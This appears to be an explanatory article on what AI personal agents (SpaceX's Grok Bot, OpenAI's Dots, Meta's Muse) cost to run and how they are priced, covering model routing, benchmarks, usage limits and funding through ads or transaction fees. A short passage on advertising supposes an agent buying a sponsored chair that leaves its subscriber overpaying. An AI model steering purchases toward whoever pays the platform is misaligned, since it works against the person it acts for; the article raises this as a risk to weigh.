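SpaceX reports profit only for the division as a whole, so the figure doesn't show whether Grok Bot makes money. Suppose 800,000 subscribers pay an average of $100 a month, and the bot costs three times that to serve. In a full quarter it would bring in $240 million, cost $720 million and lose $480 million. The division could still report a profit of $431 million if everything else in it made $911 million. Any such loss in the third quarter was probably much smaller, since Grok Bot had been on sale for seven weeks and had about half as many users.

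The division's gross margin is also a poor guide to the cost of running Grok Bot. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, which normally include the cost of serving paying customers. According to Dolphin Research, the AI division's gross margin rose from 56.8% to 64.6% in the quarter that Grok Bot launched, but the bot could still have been expensive to run. If it had brought in $50 million that quarter and cost $150 million, the margin without it would have been only slightly higher, at about 66.4%. Dolphin Research attributed the improvement to leasing, which has high margins and had become a much larger part of the business.

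The same figures imply direct costs of about $2.7 billion for the whole division. Grok Bot's serving cost was presumably lower, but this upper limit is far too loose to be useful because the $2.7 billion also covers the data centers that SpaceX leases out.

The claim that businesses were the fastest-growing category is also hard to check. EconoTimes reported that the filing did not identify the division's customers by industry or give its revenue from outside the technology sector. The investment analyst Craig Moffett argued that SpaceX's building program needed customers outside that sector. Grok Bot could help reach them, since its business users include sales and marketing departments, but the accounts don't show how much those departments pay.

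SpaceX could have afforded to keep Grok Bot's old limits for a while. It had just under $90 billion in cash at the end of September, according to Dolphin Research, so even a loss of $480 million a quarter would have used only about half a percent of that each quarter. But SpaceX also planned $35–40 billion of capital spending in the next quarter alone, and Dolphin Research expected it to start raising more money in the first half of 2027.

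Rapid growth can also turn a small loss into a large one. If Grok Bot had lost $50 million in October and its users and losses had both doubled every month, it would have lost $1.6 billion in March. Smaller allowances would reduce the loss on each heavy user, but the total loss would keep growing with the number of subscribers unless the average subscriber paid more than they cost to serve.

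## How OpenAI and Meta handle the same cost

OpenAI and Meta both launched personal agents within seven weeks of Grok Bot and have had to manage the cost of running them. OpenAI kept its agents on expensive plans until it had cheaper models to run them on. Meta lets people use its agent mostly for free and charges the heaviest users. SpaceX opened Grok Bot to a $20 plan fifteen days after launch, and the complaints about tighter limits came two months later.

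### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on agents in ChatGPT, on September 29 at its annual developer conference. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each Dot has its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps. Dots do much the same work as Grok Bot. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel, budgeting and writing software as tasks they can do.

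A Dot also looks for ways to help when it has no task, which OpenAI calls proactive research. The Dot can only read its owner's apps while doing this. The research uses compute without a request from the subscriber, but OpenAI decides how often it happens, so it can reduce the cost without refusing anyone's request.

At first, every Dot task ran on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, and the cheapest individual plan with Dots was ChatGPT Pro, from $100 a month. On November 2, the day after Musk's reply, Adam Fry, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters at a dinner in New York that Dots were "on the compute heavy side". Forlini (2026) reported in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* that bringing Dots to most users would require a breakthrough in efficiency. Fry expected one, and he expected costs to fall rapidly even as the models improved.

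Fry admitted less than Musk had. Fry did not compare the cost with revenue, and a compute-heavy service can make money if its customers pay enough.

OpenAI had also recently planned to reduce usage limits for subscribers to its $200 plan, but dropped the idea after a backlash. Instead, it doubled the limits on all its Pro plans on October 30, the day before the Halloween complaints about Grok Bot, according to McNeal (2026) in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*. The doubling mainly affected ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex, but OpenAI also kept the extended limits it had been offering on Dots. It made the change immediately, so it either had spare compute or was willing to lose more money.

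OpenAI's subscribers could object to the reduction because they knew about it, but Grok Bot's subscribers had to infer theirs from a usage meter. In the column Ghedin published, Gerard mentions a user whose reading had doubled from 33% to 66%, which is what would happen if SpaceX halved the allowance. He also quotes a Cursor forum user who saw the meter switch back and forth between 77% and 100% while working. A cut can't make the meter fall, so this is good evidence that SpaceX's meter was also faulty, at least for some users.

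### How model routing works

On November 3, OpenAI announced that it would send some Dot tasks to GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model that needs less computing power than GPT-6 Astra. This is called model routing.

In a typical system, a small program called a router estimates how difficult each request is and how much damage a mistake would do, then chooses the cheapest model likely to succeed. If the result fails a check, for example because a booking never reached the confirmation page, the system can retry with a larger model. *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026) similarly advises developers to keep the cheaper model for work it already does reliably and to use Astra for work that is difficult or where mistakes would have serious consequences.

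The 40-step invoice run from earlier can illustrate the saving. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists these API prices per million tokens:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the invoice run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | $3.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $0.56 |

The last column assumes that both models use the same number of tokens and ignores the small surcharge for storing text in the cache. A hundred such jobs would cost $375 on Astra. If a router sent the 70 easiest to GPT-6.1 Sol, the total would fall to $152. If Sol failed at ten of those and Astra had to redo them, the total would be $190, about half the cost of using Astra alone.

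At these prices, trying the cheaper model first saves money unless it fails more than 85% of the time. But this only works if something catches the failures. If the cheaper model enters the wrong amount and nobody notices, OpenAI still saves money, but the customer overpays a supplier.

Routing a whole job to one model is usually better than switching models halfway through. One model can't use another's cache, so Astra would read the entire history at full price when it took over. An 88,000-token history would cost 88 cents instead of about 9.

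Routing also has diminishing returns. In the example without failures, the 30 jobs still on Astra account for about three quarters of the remaining $152. To save much more, OpenAI would have to make the large model cheaper to run or find a smaller one that can do the hard jobs.

A smaller model can also use up its price advantage by writing more. *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* records what several models charged for the same short request for a drawing. With reasoning effort set to high, GPT-6 Astra cost 18.37 cents and GPT-5.6 Terra, an older version of Terra, cost 3.74 cents. At the maximum setting, Terra wrote far more tokens than Astra and cost 32.09 cents, about half of Astra's 63.21 and well above Astra's cost at high effort. A router therefore has to choose how long the model reasons as well as which model to use. (This was one drawing per setting, so the exact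 ratios don't mean much.)

The best model also depends on the type of work. GPT-6 Astra's price per token was 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it cost about the same in coding tests because it used only about a third as many tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's own test found no such saving on everyday chores.

### LifeVal and the one-seventh claim

That test is LifeVal, which OpenAI introduced on November 2. According to OpenAI's *LifeVal*, it measures how well AI helps people with everyday tasks, such as finding childcare, managing money and filling in government forms. 박 (2026) explained on a Korean developer forum, in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, how OpenAI built it and extracted the figures behind its charts.

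OpenAI started with surveys of how people spend their days. It then asked 3,995 people how much they would want a personal assistant's help with various tasks, and chose 169 tasks. The published examples include an application for food assistance in Texas, a house search in Pennsylvania and concert tickets in Ann Arbor. Each model attempts every task several times. OpenAI averages the scores for each task, then averages those results across all 169 tasks.

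| Model | Release date | LifeVal score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 80.6% |

Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 but cost 1.9 to 2.4 times as much per attempt at the same reasoning setting. At the maximum setting, their scores were almost identical, and the estimated API cost per attempt was $9.65 for GPT-5.6 and $20.04 for Astra. So some of the efficiency Fry was hoping for was already available when OpenAI launched Dots on Astra, because GPT-5.6 could do everyday tasks about equally well for half the price. OpenAI may have chosen Astra because Dots also write software and manage long projects.

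OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Sol, which it says costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on more challenging everyday tasks, as measured by LifeVal. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported the claim on December 2. If Astra costs about twice as much as GPT-5.6, Sol costs roughly 30% as much as GPT-5.6. Cutting costs by about two thirds between July and November is still very fast, but about half of the sevenfold improvement reverses an increase that OpenAI introduced in September.

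The comparison is probably also one of prices. LifeVal's published costs estimate what a developer would pay, and OpenAI can lower its prices without using less compute. In the invoice example, GPT-6.1 Sol costs 15% as much as Astra, already close to one-seventh, even though both models use the same number of tokens, so OpenAI may have needed only modest technical progress after September to reach one-seventh.

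OpenAI also appears to have made real technical progress. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that when the company halved some of its prices in September, it credited improvements in caching and in how it runs its models.

Outsiders can't check the LifeVal result because OpenAI has not released the full task list, the scoring method or the software it used. As 박 points out, a score of 80.6% doesn't necessarily mean the model completed 80.6% of the tasks, since OpenAI may give partial credit. GPT-6 Astra came first on ShellBench, an outside test of 100 everyday jobs such as reconciling expenses and booking venues, but completed only 62.5%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*.

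The tests use different tasks, so the scores don't contradict each other. If an agent succeeds 62.5% of the time and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each completed job costs on average 1.6 times as much as a single attempt. A cheaper model that fails more often therefore saves less per completed job than the difference in price.

### Dots on the $20 plan

On December 2, OpenAI added Dots to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. It had tested them with some Plus subscribers in November, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). Samir Ahmed, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told reporters that the company could offer Dots on more plans because its models had become more capable and used tokens more efficiently.

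The arithmetic makes this plausible. A Plus subscriber pays a fifth as much as a $100 subscriber. If a task costs a seventh as much as it did on Astra, OpenAI can spend the same share of the subscription price and run 1.4 times as many tasks for a Plus subscriber as it could for a $100 subscriber in September.

But this doesn't show that either plan makes money. At API prices, one LifeVal attempt on Astra at maximum effort costs as much as a month of Plus. At one-seventh of that cost, the subscription would pay for seven attempts. If OpenAI's own cost is also a quarter of the API price, as SemiAnalysis seems to have assumed, the subscription would pay for 28, or about one a day. Most tasks don't need maximum effort, so it probably covers more tasks than that. The same $20 also has to cover subscribers' use of the rest of ChatGPT, though.

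OpenAI contains its costs by limiting how much work a Dot can do each day. It has temporarily raised the limit for Plus subscribers and warned that the limit may fall, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026). Subscribers who reach the limit can still chat with their Dot, but the Dot can't start new tasks in other threads until the limit resets. Tasks it starts in ChatGPT Work or Codex also count toward those products' own limits.

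OpenAI has not published the permanent limit, so outsiders cannot calculate what a fully used Plus subscription will cost the company. OpenAI might lose money on every active subscriber if the limit is generous, while a very low limit would make Dots cheap to offer but not very useful.

Because the Plus limit resets daily, a subscriber who runs out waits a day at most, while a Grok Bot subscriber who uses up the weekly allowance on Monday may wait most of a week. A daily limit also stops people from concentrating a week's work into one afternoon, which helps OpenAI predict how many chips it needs. But unused allowance doesn't carry over to the next day, so someone with a large job every Friday would do better with a weekly allowance of the same total size.

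OpenAI has warned people that the limit may fall, which also makes a later cut less likely to feel like a betrayal. SpaceX, by contrast, had promised existing subscribers in October that nothing would change if they kept their plans.

OpenAI had reasons other than cost to expand access. Meta was already offering a mostly free competitor, and OpenAI was willing to lose money. Forlini, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. The same article says it was struggling to raise $20 billion from investors, which makes long-term subsidies harder to afford. The December 2 launch is good evidence that Dots became cheaper to run, but weak evidence that they are profitable at $20.

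### Meta's Muse

Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, three weeks before Dots. Muse also works from a dedicated computer in the cloud. Most uses are free, and Meta sells subscriptions to heavier users, as Riley reports. Muse has gained 10 million users since launch. It is expensive to run, and Meta expects to make it ten times as compute-efficient within a year.

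Charging only heavy users avoids the adverse selection that flat prices cause, but the free users bring in no subscription revenue. In the earlier example, 100 people made 580 runs a week at a total cost of $715. If the ten heavy users paid all of it, each would owe about $310 a month. If the runs cost a tenth as much, each would owe about $31, which is close to what many people already pay for an AI subscription.

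The tenfold improvement therefore matters more to Meta than it would to a company that charges everyone, but user growth could cancel it out. If Muse costs an average of $3 per user per month (an invented figure), 10 million users cost $30 million a month. After a tenfold improvement they would cost $3 million, but 100 million users would again cost $30 million. SpaceX gets a monthly payment from each new subscriber, whereas Meta would need more paying heavy users or other income, such as transaction fees.

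### What the comparison can show

| | Grok Bot | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2026 | August 11 | September 29 | September 8 |
| Time from launch to a $20 plan | 15 days | 64 days | Mostly free from the start |
| Main control on heavy use | Weekly allowance | Daily work limit | Paid plans for heavier users |
| How the company describes the cost | "Unsustainably high relative to revenue" | "On the compute heavy side" | Expects tenfold better efficiency within a year |

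High costs are clearly not unique to SpaceX, since OpenAI and Meta have also treated compute as a constraint. OpenAI's decision to keep Dots off its $20 plan for two months and Meta's need for a tenfold improvement suggest that Grok Bot's problem is not only that Musk priced it badly.

The problem is also at least partly technical, since OpenAI reduced the cost of everyday tasks by switching them to different models. SpaceX could do the same alongside the token optimization that Musk announced in August.

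But pricing decisions made SpaceX's problem more visible. OpenAI tested Dots on people who paid at least $100 and expanded access after finding savings. SpaceX expanded access first, so any later cut took away something people were used to. However, OpenAI's approach gave Meta almost three months to attract users while most ChatGPT subscribers had no Dot.

These facts can't show which product is cheapest to run or closest to making a profit. Meta's 10 million users include people who pay nothing, while SpaceX's 800,000 weekly users all pay. The products also run on different models, and their customers probably use them for different work.

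At list prices, the monthly fee for the $100 ChatGPT plan would pay for about 27 invoice runs on GPT-6 Astra, while the fee for the $20 Cursor Pro plan would pay for 16 on Grok 4.6. OpenAI's plan seems better able to cover its serving costs, even though Astra costs three times as much per run. But the comparison would reverse if Astra needed twice as many tokens as Grok for the same run, or if OpenAI's subscribers gave their agents far more work.

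### Whether personal agents can pay

On November 3, Fortune asked in a headline whether the push for personal agents was "dead on arrival". Forlini noted that agents use more compute as they become more powerful and run more of the time, and wondered whether OpenAI could ever catch up with its own agents' demand for compute.

Gerard thinks AI companies' business depended on a bad bet that running the models would become cheap enough to make a profit. In his account, they sold chatbots below cost to attract customers, but then began using hundreds or thousands of times as many tokens per request for slightly better results, so customers' bills kept rising even though tokens became cheaper.

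Gerard is right that token use has risen enormously, as Bai and colleagues showed for coding agents. But customers get more for the extra tokens than "slightly better" suggests. On LifeVal, OpenAI's models improved from 49.3% to 80.0% in seven months. Gerard's description does fit GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0.6 points more than GPT-5.6 on that test for about twice the cost, but GPT-6.2 Sol has since made this type of work much cheaper.

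In *Cybertruck and Grok Bot are hitting a wall*, published in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Centers (2026) instead presents Grok Bot's trouble, along with the Cybertruck's, as part of Musk's retreat from several projects. He writes that he had learned never to doubt Musk but now sees real reason to. Even if he is right about Musk, that is weak evidence about whether OpenAI or Meta can make money from agents.

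The strongest argument against personal agents is that their use has no natural limit. Some chores do have one, since a household with ten bills a month won't get more bills when the model becomes cheaper. But OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also suggests having a Dot watch apartment listings across websites, or keep looking for customers as a small business grows. A Dot could check twice as many websites twice as often and still find useful work, and on a flat fee the company pays for the extra computing.

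The strongest argument for them is that the cost of a given task is falling very quickly for several independent reasons. Companies can use smaller models, use fewer tokens per task, improve caching and buy better chips. Nusca (2026) reports in *Will compute curtail the personal AI agent push?* that OpenAI is also developing its own chip, Jalapeño, and plans to deploy it at scale next year.

To see how much growth in use a company could afford, suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and gives the agent 100 tasks that cost the company 50 cents each.

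| | Tasks a month | Cost per task | Monthly cost | Left from $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any saving | 100 | $0.50 | $50 | −$30 |
| Cost falls to one-seventh | 100 | $0.07 | $7 | $13 |
| Use also doubles | 200 | $0.07 | $14 | $6 |
| Use also grows fivefold | 500 | $0.07 | $36 | −$16 |

After the sevenfold reduction, the company breaks even on a subscriber who runs 280 tasks a month. If use per subscriber grows by 10% a month, it reaches that level in about eleven months, or in less than six at 20% a month. The company then needs another improvement, a higher price or a tighter limit.

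If Meta's expected tenfold gain were spread evenly over a year, the cost of a task would fall by about 17% each month. Use per person could then grow by 21% a month, or tenfold over the year, without making the average user more expensive. Some people might increase their use that much, but it seems high for an average user, particularly as products that grow quickly also attract people who only try them occasionally.

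If recent progress continues, costs could therefore fall faster than use per subscriber grows. The most important missing number in the debate is how fast that use is growing. Musk gave no rate for Grok Bot, and neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have published one for its agent.

Companies also need enough chips to run their agents. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and it expects the growth to slow. If the compute needed per task also fell to a third, the same chips could handle almost 14 times as many tasks as a year earlier. That would be plenty for a mature product, but Grok Bot's user count was doubling every month when SpaceX last reported it. At that rate, demand would grow 14-fold in under four months even if each person's use stayed the same.

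Grok Bot could sustain that for a while by taking a larger share of existing capacity, but it would have to compete for it. Forlini reports that Anthropic has agreed to purchases worth $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic still lists a shortage of compute as a major risk. If the rising prices that SpaceX's tenants pay are typical of the market, demand has been growing faster than supply despite the 4.6-fold increase. In that case, a company that used less compute per task could save less money than it expected.

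Whatever happens to demand, a company can avoid unlimited losses by lowering its usage limit until the average subscriber costs less to serve than they pay. But the work the agent can do within that limit then has to be worth $20 or $30 a month.

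## Who pays: usage billing, advertising, transaction fees and Musk's predictions of abundance

Suppose a subscriber on the $30 plan gives Grok Bot work that costs SpaceX $10 a week. The subscription brings in $6.92 a week, leaving a gap of $3.08. SpaceX can close the gap by cutting the allowance, but it has other options that put the cost on different people. The table assumes that an ad earns 2 cents each time someone sees it and that a company takes 3% of each purchase its agent makes.

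| Way to close the gap | What it would take | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller allowance | 31% less work | The subscriber, who gets less done |
| Higher price | $43 a month instead of $30 | Every subscriber, including light users |
| Usage billing | At least $3.08 a week in extra charges | Subscribers who give their bots the most work |
| Advertising | 154 ad views a week | Advertisers, and their customers through higher prices |
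| Transaction fees | $103 of purchases a week | Merchants, and their customers through higher prices |
| Continued subsidy | $160 a year per subscriber | Shareholders |

To keep up the subsidy, SpaceX could sell more shares or borrow more money, as Gerard points out in the column that Ghedin published.

### Usage billing at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

송 reports that three of SpaceX's competitors changed or discussed how they charge for AI in the same week as Musk's reply. Microsoft discussed its pricing on October 28, Anthropic changed its pricing on October 30, and OpenAI changed its pricing on October 31. All three acted before Musk wrote about Grok Bot's costs, so none was responding to him.

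OpenAI announced its change on a help page, *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. From December, subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Business plans would have one allowance for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, much like the shared pool on The X Subscription. Subscribers who use up their allowance can wait for a reset, move to a bigger plan or buy credits.

*ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) explained that OpenAI's new allowance counts tokens instead of messages. A one-line question uses as much of a message allowance as a request to analyze a 150,000-token report, but under a token allowance the report uses about 75 times as much as a question with 2,000 tokens of input. People who ask many short questions therefore gain, while people who submit long documents or jobs lose. OpenAI also exempted Instant chat, its quick-answer mode, so the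 change should hardly affect casual users.

OpenAI expected most subscribers to wait for resets no more often than before. But by November 25 it had not disclosed the size of the new allowance, so nobody outside the company could check this.

Some subscribers objected immediately. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*, a November 3 opinion piece, predicted that many paying customers would be unhappy that long projects and ordinary ChatGPT use would draw on the same allowance.

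In late November OpenAI made another change that affected limits more directly. It told Codex users by email that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests to its GPT-6.2 models, and that they would now reach their limits sooner at the same price. The email gave no figures, according to *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026). TechRadar later reported that subscribers could use up their allowance up to 40% faster. At that rate, the same allowance covers 29% less work.

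That report, *'I'm already down 25% in seven minutes!'*, takes its title from a ChatGPT Plus subscriber on Reddit who had used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes. At that pace the allowance would run out after 28 minutes, leaving the subscriber to wait more than four and a half hours. One person's usage is weak evidence about the average, and it is unclear what the subscriber had asked ChatGPT to do. The shared allowance and the new counting also arrived so close together that a subscriber could not easily tell which was responsible for the rapid usage.

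OpenAI then reset the ChatGPT Work and Codex allowances of every paid account at the same time on December 2, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Sets Global Reset for ChatGPT Work and Codex Usage Limits*. A month earlier, the Grok Bot subscriber had asked Musk for this kind of reset. OpenAI was no more open than SpaceX about the size of its allowances, but it did tell customers that they would reach their limits sooner and why.

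### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic, by contrast, loosened the limits on its $200 plan. It renamed the plan from Max 20x to Ultra and removed the limit on how much a subscriber can use in five hours, but kept the weekly limit, as EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported. The $100 plan, now called Max, still has both limits, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*.

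A five-hour limit controls when people use an AI system more than how much they use it. If a plan includes 100 units a week and allows at most 10 in any five-hour period, a subscriber needs at least ten periods to use everything. Without the five-hour limit, the subscriber could use all 100 units in one afternoon. The maximum weekly cost is the same in both cases, but the company would need more chips to handle that afternoon's use.

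OpenAI gave this reason in August for bringing back a five-hour limit for Plus subscribers. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex and ChatGPT, said the limit evened out the load on the company's computers, which let it keep the weekly allowance generous, according to the technology site tbreak. He also said that casual users had been accidentally using up a whole week's allowance.

Dropping the five-hour limit probably also increases the total use Anthropic has to serve, because some subscribers who kept hitting it must have ended the week with unused allowance. *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026) explains that Anthropic removed the limit only for accounts that pass an automatic check of their account and payment history, which it uses to prevent fraud and abuse. Without such a check, someone with a stolen card could use a week's worth of computing before the bank noticed.

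Anthropic also gives heavy users less of a discount than SpaceX does. Despite its old name, the $200 plan includes ten times the weekly usage of the entry-level Pro plan, and the $100 plan includes five times. Both therefore cost $20 a month per Pro-sized allowance, while Pro itself costs $17, according to 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026). SpaceX gives its best rate to the subscribers most likely to use their whole allowance, which makes its losses harder to control.

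Competition also limits how much of their costs these companies can pass on to subscribers. 智东西 described Anthropic's change as an attempt to win and keep users, a day after OpenAI doubled the allowances on its Pro plans and its most expensive Business seats. Sottiaux replied to Anthropic's announcement on X by suggesting a 28-day reset period.

In May, after agreeing to lease computing capacity from SpaceX, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool for most paid plans and stopped lowering them at busy times. It credited the SpaceX agreement and other recent deals in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Chips that SpaceX might have used for its own subscribers have therefore helped raise limits for a competitor's subscribers.

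### From seats to consumption

Microsoft sells mainly to businesses, which have usually paid a fixed monthly price per seat, meaning each employee who uses its software. On October 28 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the business model was expanding from per-seat subscriptions to consumption. According to 송, he also said that the number of customers using credits for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, under usage-based billing had grown by more than 75% during the quarter. Nadella did not give the number of customers, so the growth could be from a small base.

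Charging for consumption removes the adverse selection that comes with flat prices. Suppose a company buys seats for 100 employees at $30 each, and ten of them run agents all day. The seller receives $3,000 however much those ten use. If the seller charges for consumption instead, the company pays for their heavy use, and its managers have a reason to ask whether the work is worth the money.

Usage billing also moves the risk of a badly run job from the seller to the customer. When an agent wastes tokens, as in the most expensive attempts that Bai and colleagues studied, a company selling a flat plan absorbs the cost as long as the subscriber has allowance left. A customer paying by the token gets a larger bill, even if the job fails.

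Charging by the token gives the seller a worse incentive than charging a flat fee, because the company makes more money when its agent takes longer to finish a job. Under a flat fee, it makes more when the agent needs fewer steps. Competition should limit this problem for customers who compare bills, but few people know how many tokens their job should have needed.

A fixed price per job would put the risk back on the seller. OpenAI's credit rate card for business and education customers already sets a fixed number of credits per message, task or minute for some features, and charges by the token for others. A fixed price works best when jobs are similar, because otherwise customers will save their hardest jobs for the fixed-price plan.

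Individuals increasingly pay a flat fee for use up to a limit and are billed by usage after that. *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes Anthropic's version, which charges API prices for anything beyond the plan. Subscribers have to turn it on, can set a monthly limit and see a notice when they start spending credits. The Cursor customer who found unexpected charges in August had asked for something similar. Anthropic does not normally refund unused credits, and those bought on or after December 7 generally expire after a year, so some of its revenue will come from credits that are never used.

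Usage billing at API prices can bring in much more than SpaceX needs to cover its loss. If serving costs a quarter of the API price, the subscriber in the opening example would pay about $12 for the last $3.08 of computing. SpaceX would then receive $19 a week for work that costs it $10. In practice, many subscribers would stop at the limit instead, which would end the loss but bring in no extra revenue.

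Whether people accept such a bill depends on what the agent does for them. The technology journalist Casey Newton estimated that OpenAI's agent did about two hours of work for him in exchange for 15 minutes of his own, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). If his time is worth $50 an hour, he gained about $87, so an extra $12 would still be a bargain. Someone who uses an agent to watch apartment listings out of curiosity would probably turn it off rather than pay that much.

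On November 1, Amjad Masad warned of a coming "rug pull" for subsidized subscriptions. He was only partly right about the following month. OpenAI's change to its counting fits his warning, but Anthropic had just removed a limit and OpenAI had just doubled several allowances. Masad also had a commercial interest, because his company, Replit, sells an AI coding service that competes with those subscriptions.

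### Whether advertising could pay for Grok Bot

Musk proposed making advertisers pay for Grok's computing a year before Grok Bot came out. In August 2025, he told advertisers in a live discussion on X that the company would focus on paying for its expensive GPUs. Marketers would be able to pay to appear among Grok's suggestions, the Financial Times reported. Someone who asked Grok how to solve a problem might see an ad for a product that solves it.

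This suits a chatbot for the same reason that ads suit a search engine. The user has just described what they want and is looking at the screen when the answer arrives.

Grok Bot's users often don't look at it until a bot needs their approval. A subscriber who approves five requests a day and sees one ad each time would see 35 ads a week. At 2 cents each, those ads would bring in 70 cents, less than a quarter of the $3.08 gap in the opening example.

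Advertising could not realistically cover the cost of serving heavy users. By the earlier estimate, the September developer's full Ultra allowance would have cost SpaceX $109 a week more than he paid. To cover the difference, he would have had to see 5,450 ads a week, or one every 74 seconds for 16 hours a day.

Facebook, one of the most successful advertising businesses, earned $68.44 per user in the United States and Canada in the last quarter of 2023, or about $5.26 a week. If Grok Bot earned as much per user, ads would more than cover the gap for the $10-a-week user but only about 5% of it for the developer. Facebook's users also spend much of their time scrolling past ads, whereas Grok Bot is supposed to reduce the time people spend looking at a screen.

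SpaceX could instead show ads to users of the free Grok chatbot and spend the revenue on Grok Bot. But each additional bot job would still cost SpaceX money without bringing in any.

An advertiser might pay more to influence a subscriber's bot than to reach the subscriber. Suppose a subscriber asks a bot to order an office chair for under $200. One suitable chair costs $150. Another is no better and costs $180, but its maker pays SpaceX $15 for each sale. If the bot buys the second chair, SpaceX earns $15 and the subscriber overpays by $30. A person shopping on a website could compare the two and ignore the one marked as sponsored, but a subscriber who leaves the choice to a bot may never see the cheaper chair.

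SpaceX could reduce the problem by showing sponsored products only when the bot asks for approval, labeled and next to the unsponsored alternative. Businesses would be harder to persuade. A company that lets a bot handle its purchasing needs to know that the bot is choosing the best supplier, and it would probably rather pay a higher subscription than be unsure.

### Meta's cut of purchases

Newsroom America reports that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta plans to fund its agent, Muse, by taking a cut of transactions. Meta does not appear to have announced a rate, so the calculations here use 3%.

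If someone asks Muse to book a $400 flight, Meta receives $12. If finding and booking the flight takes five agent runs at $1.23 each, the cost of the invoice run with caching, Meta spends $6.15 and keeps $5.85. If the same person then buys a $15 phone case in a single run, Meta receives 45 cents, for a net loss of 78 cents. At these costs, a purchase that takes one run must be worth at least $41 for Meta to break even, though the tenfold efficiency gain Meta expects would lower this to about $4.

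Meta also has to pay for work that doesn't end in a purchase, such as tidying an inbox or filling in a government form, which brings in nothing however much computing it uses. If Muse costs an average of $3 per user per month, as in the earlier example, then to cover the cost its 10 million users would have to spend $1 billion a month through it, or $100 each. If only one user in five shops this way, each of those shoppers would have to spend $500 a month.

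Merchants would pay the fee, but they could pass it on to customers through higher prices. Suppose a shop makes a tenth of its sales through Muse and raises all its prices by 0.3% to make up for the 3% fee. People who don't use Muse make the other nine tenths of the purchases, so they would pay 90% of the fee.

A transaction fee gives Meta more reason to make Muse reliable than billing by the token does, because Meta earns nothing and bears the cost if the agent fails to complete the purchase. But Meta also earns more from a $600 flight than from a $400 one, and nothing when Muse advises its owner to keep their old phone. The owner has to trust that this doesn't affect the advice, much as with advertising.

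Fees like these could help pay for some uses of Grok Bot. If a user followed Musk's suggestion to buy family presents with it and spent $500, a 3% fee would bring in $15, half the monthly price of the Premium plan. But entering invoices or fixing software involves no purchase on which to charge a fee, and SpaceX has been selling Grok Bot largely for that kind of work.

### Musk's forecast of abundance

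Early on October 29, three and a half days before describing Grok Bot's costs as unsustainable, Musk posted on X that saving for the distant future was "pointless with the advent of super intelligent abundance". *Elon Musk, Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars, Says Saving Money* (Landymore, 2026) reproduces the post.

He had been making similar predictions for almost a year. In December 2025 he wrote that there would be no poverty in the future and that a "universal high income" would make savings unnecessary, according to Internetua's *Ілон Маск закликав не накопичувати гроші на старість* (2026). In January he said on a podcast that if his predictions about technology came true, people would not need to worry about saving for retirement over the next 10 or 20 years. In April he proposed that the federal government pay for the universal high income, according to Pavithran's *Elon Musk's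 bold AI prediction*. That summer he told The Economist that AI could surpass the combined intelligence of humanity within about five years.

Landymore called the October post hypocritical because Musk's fortune had passed $900 billion and he gives little of it away. The criticism is fair to Musk as a source of financial advice for people living paycheck to paycheck, but it has no bearing on whether his forecast is correct.

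Other critics used Grok Bot against Musk. 黄 reports that after Musk replied about its cost, someone on X found the earlier post and remarked that everything had changed in just three days. Gerard joked that it was a pity Musk's vision was for the future and not the present, and concluded that "superintelligent abundance" was worth nothing against real money when bills came due.

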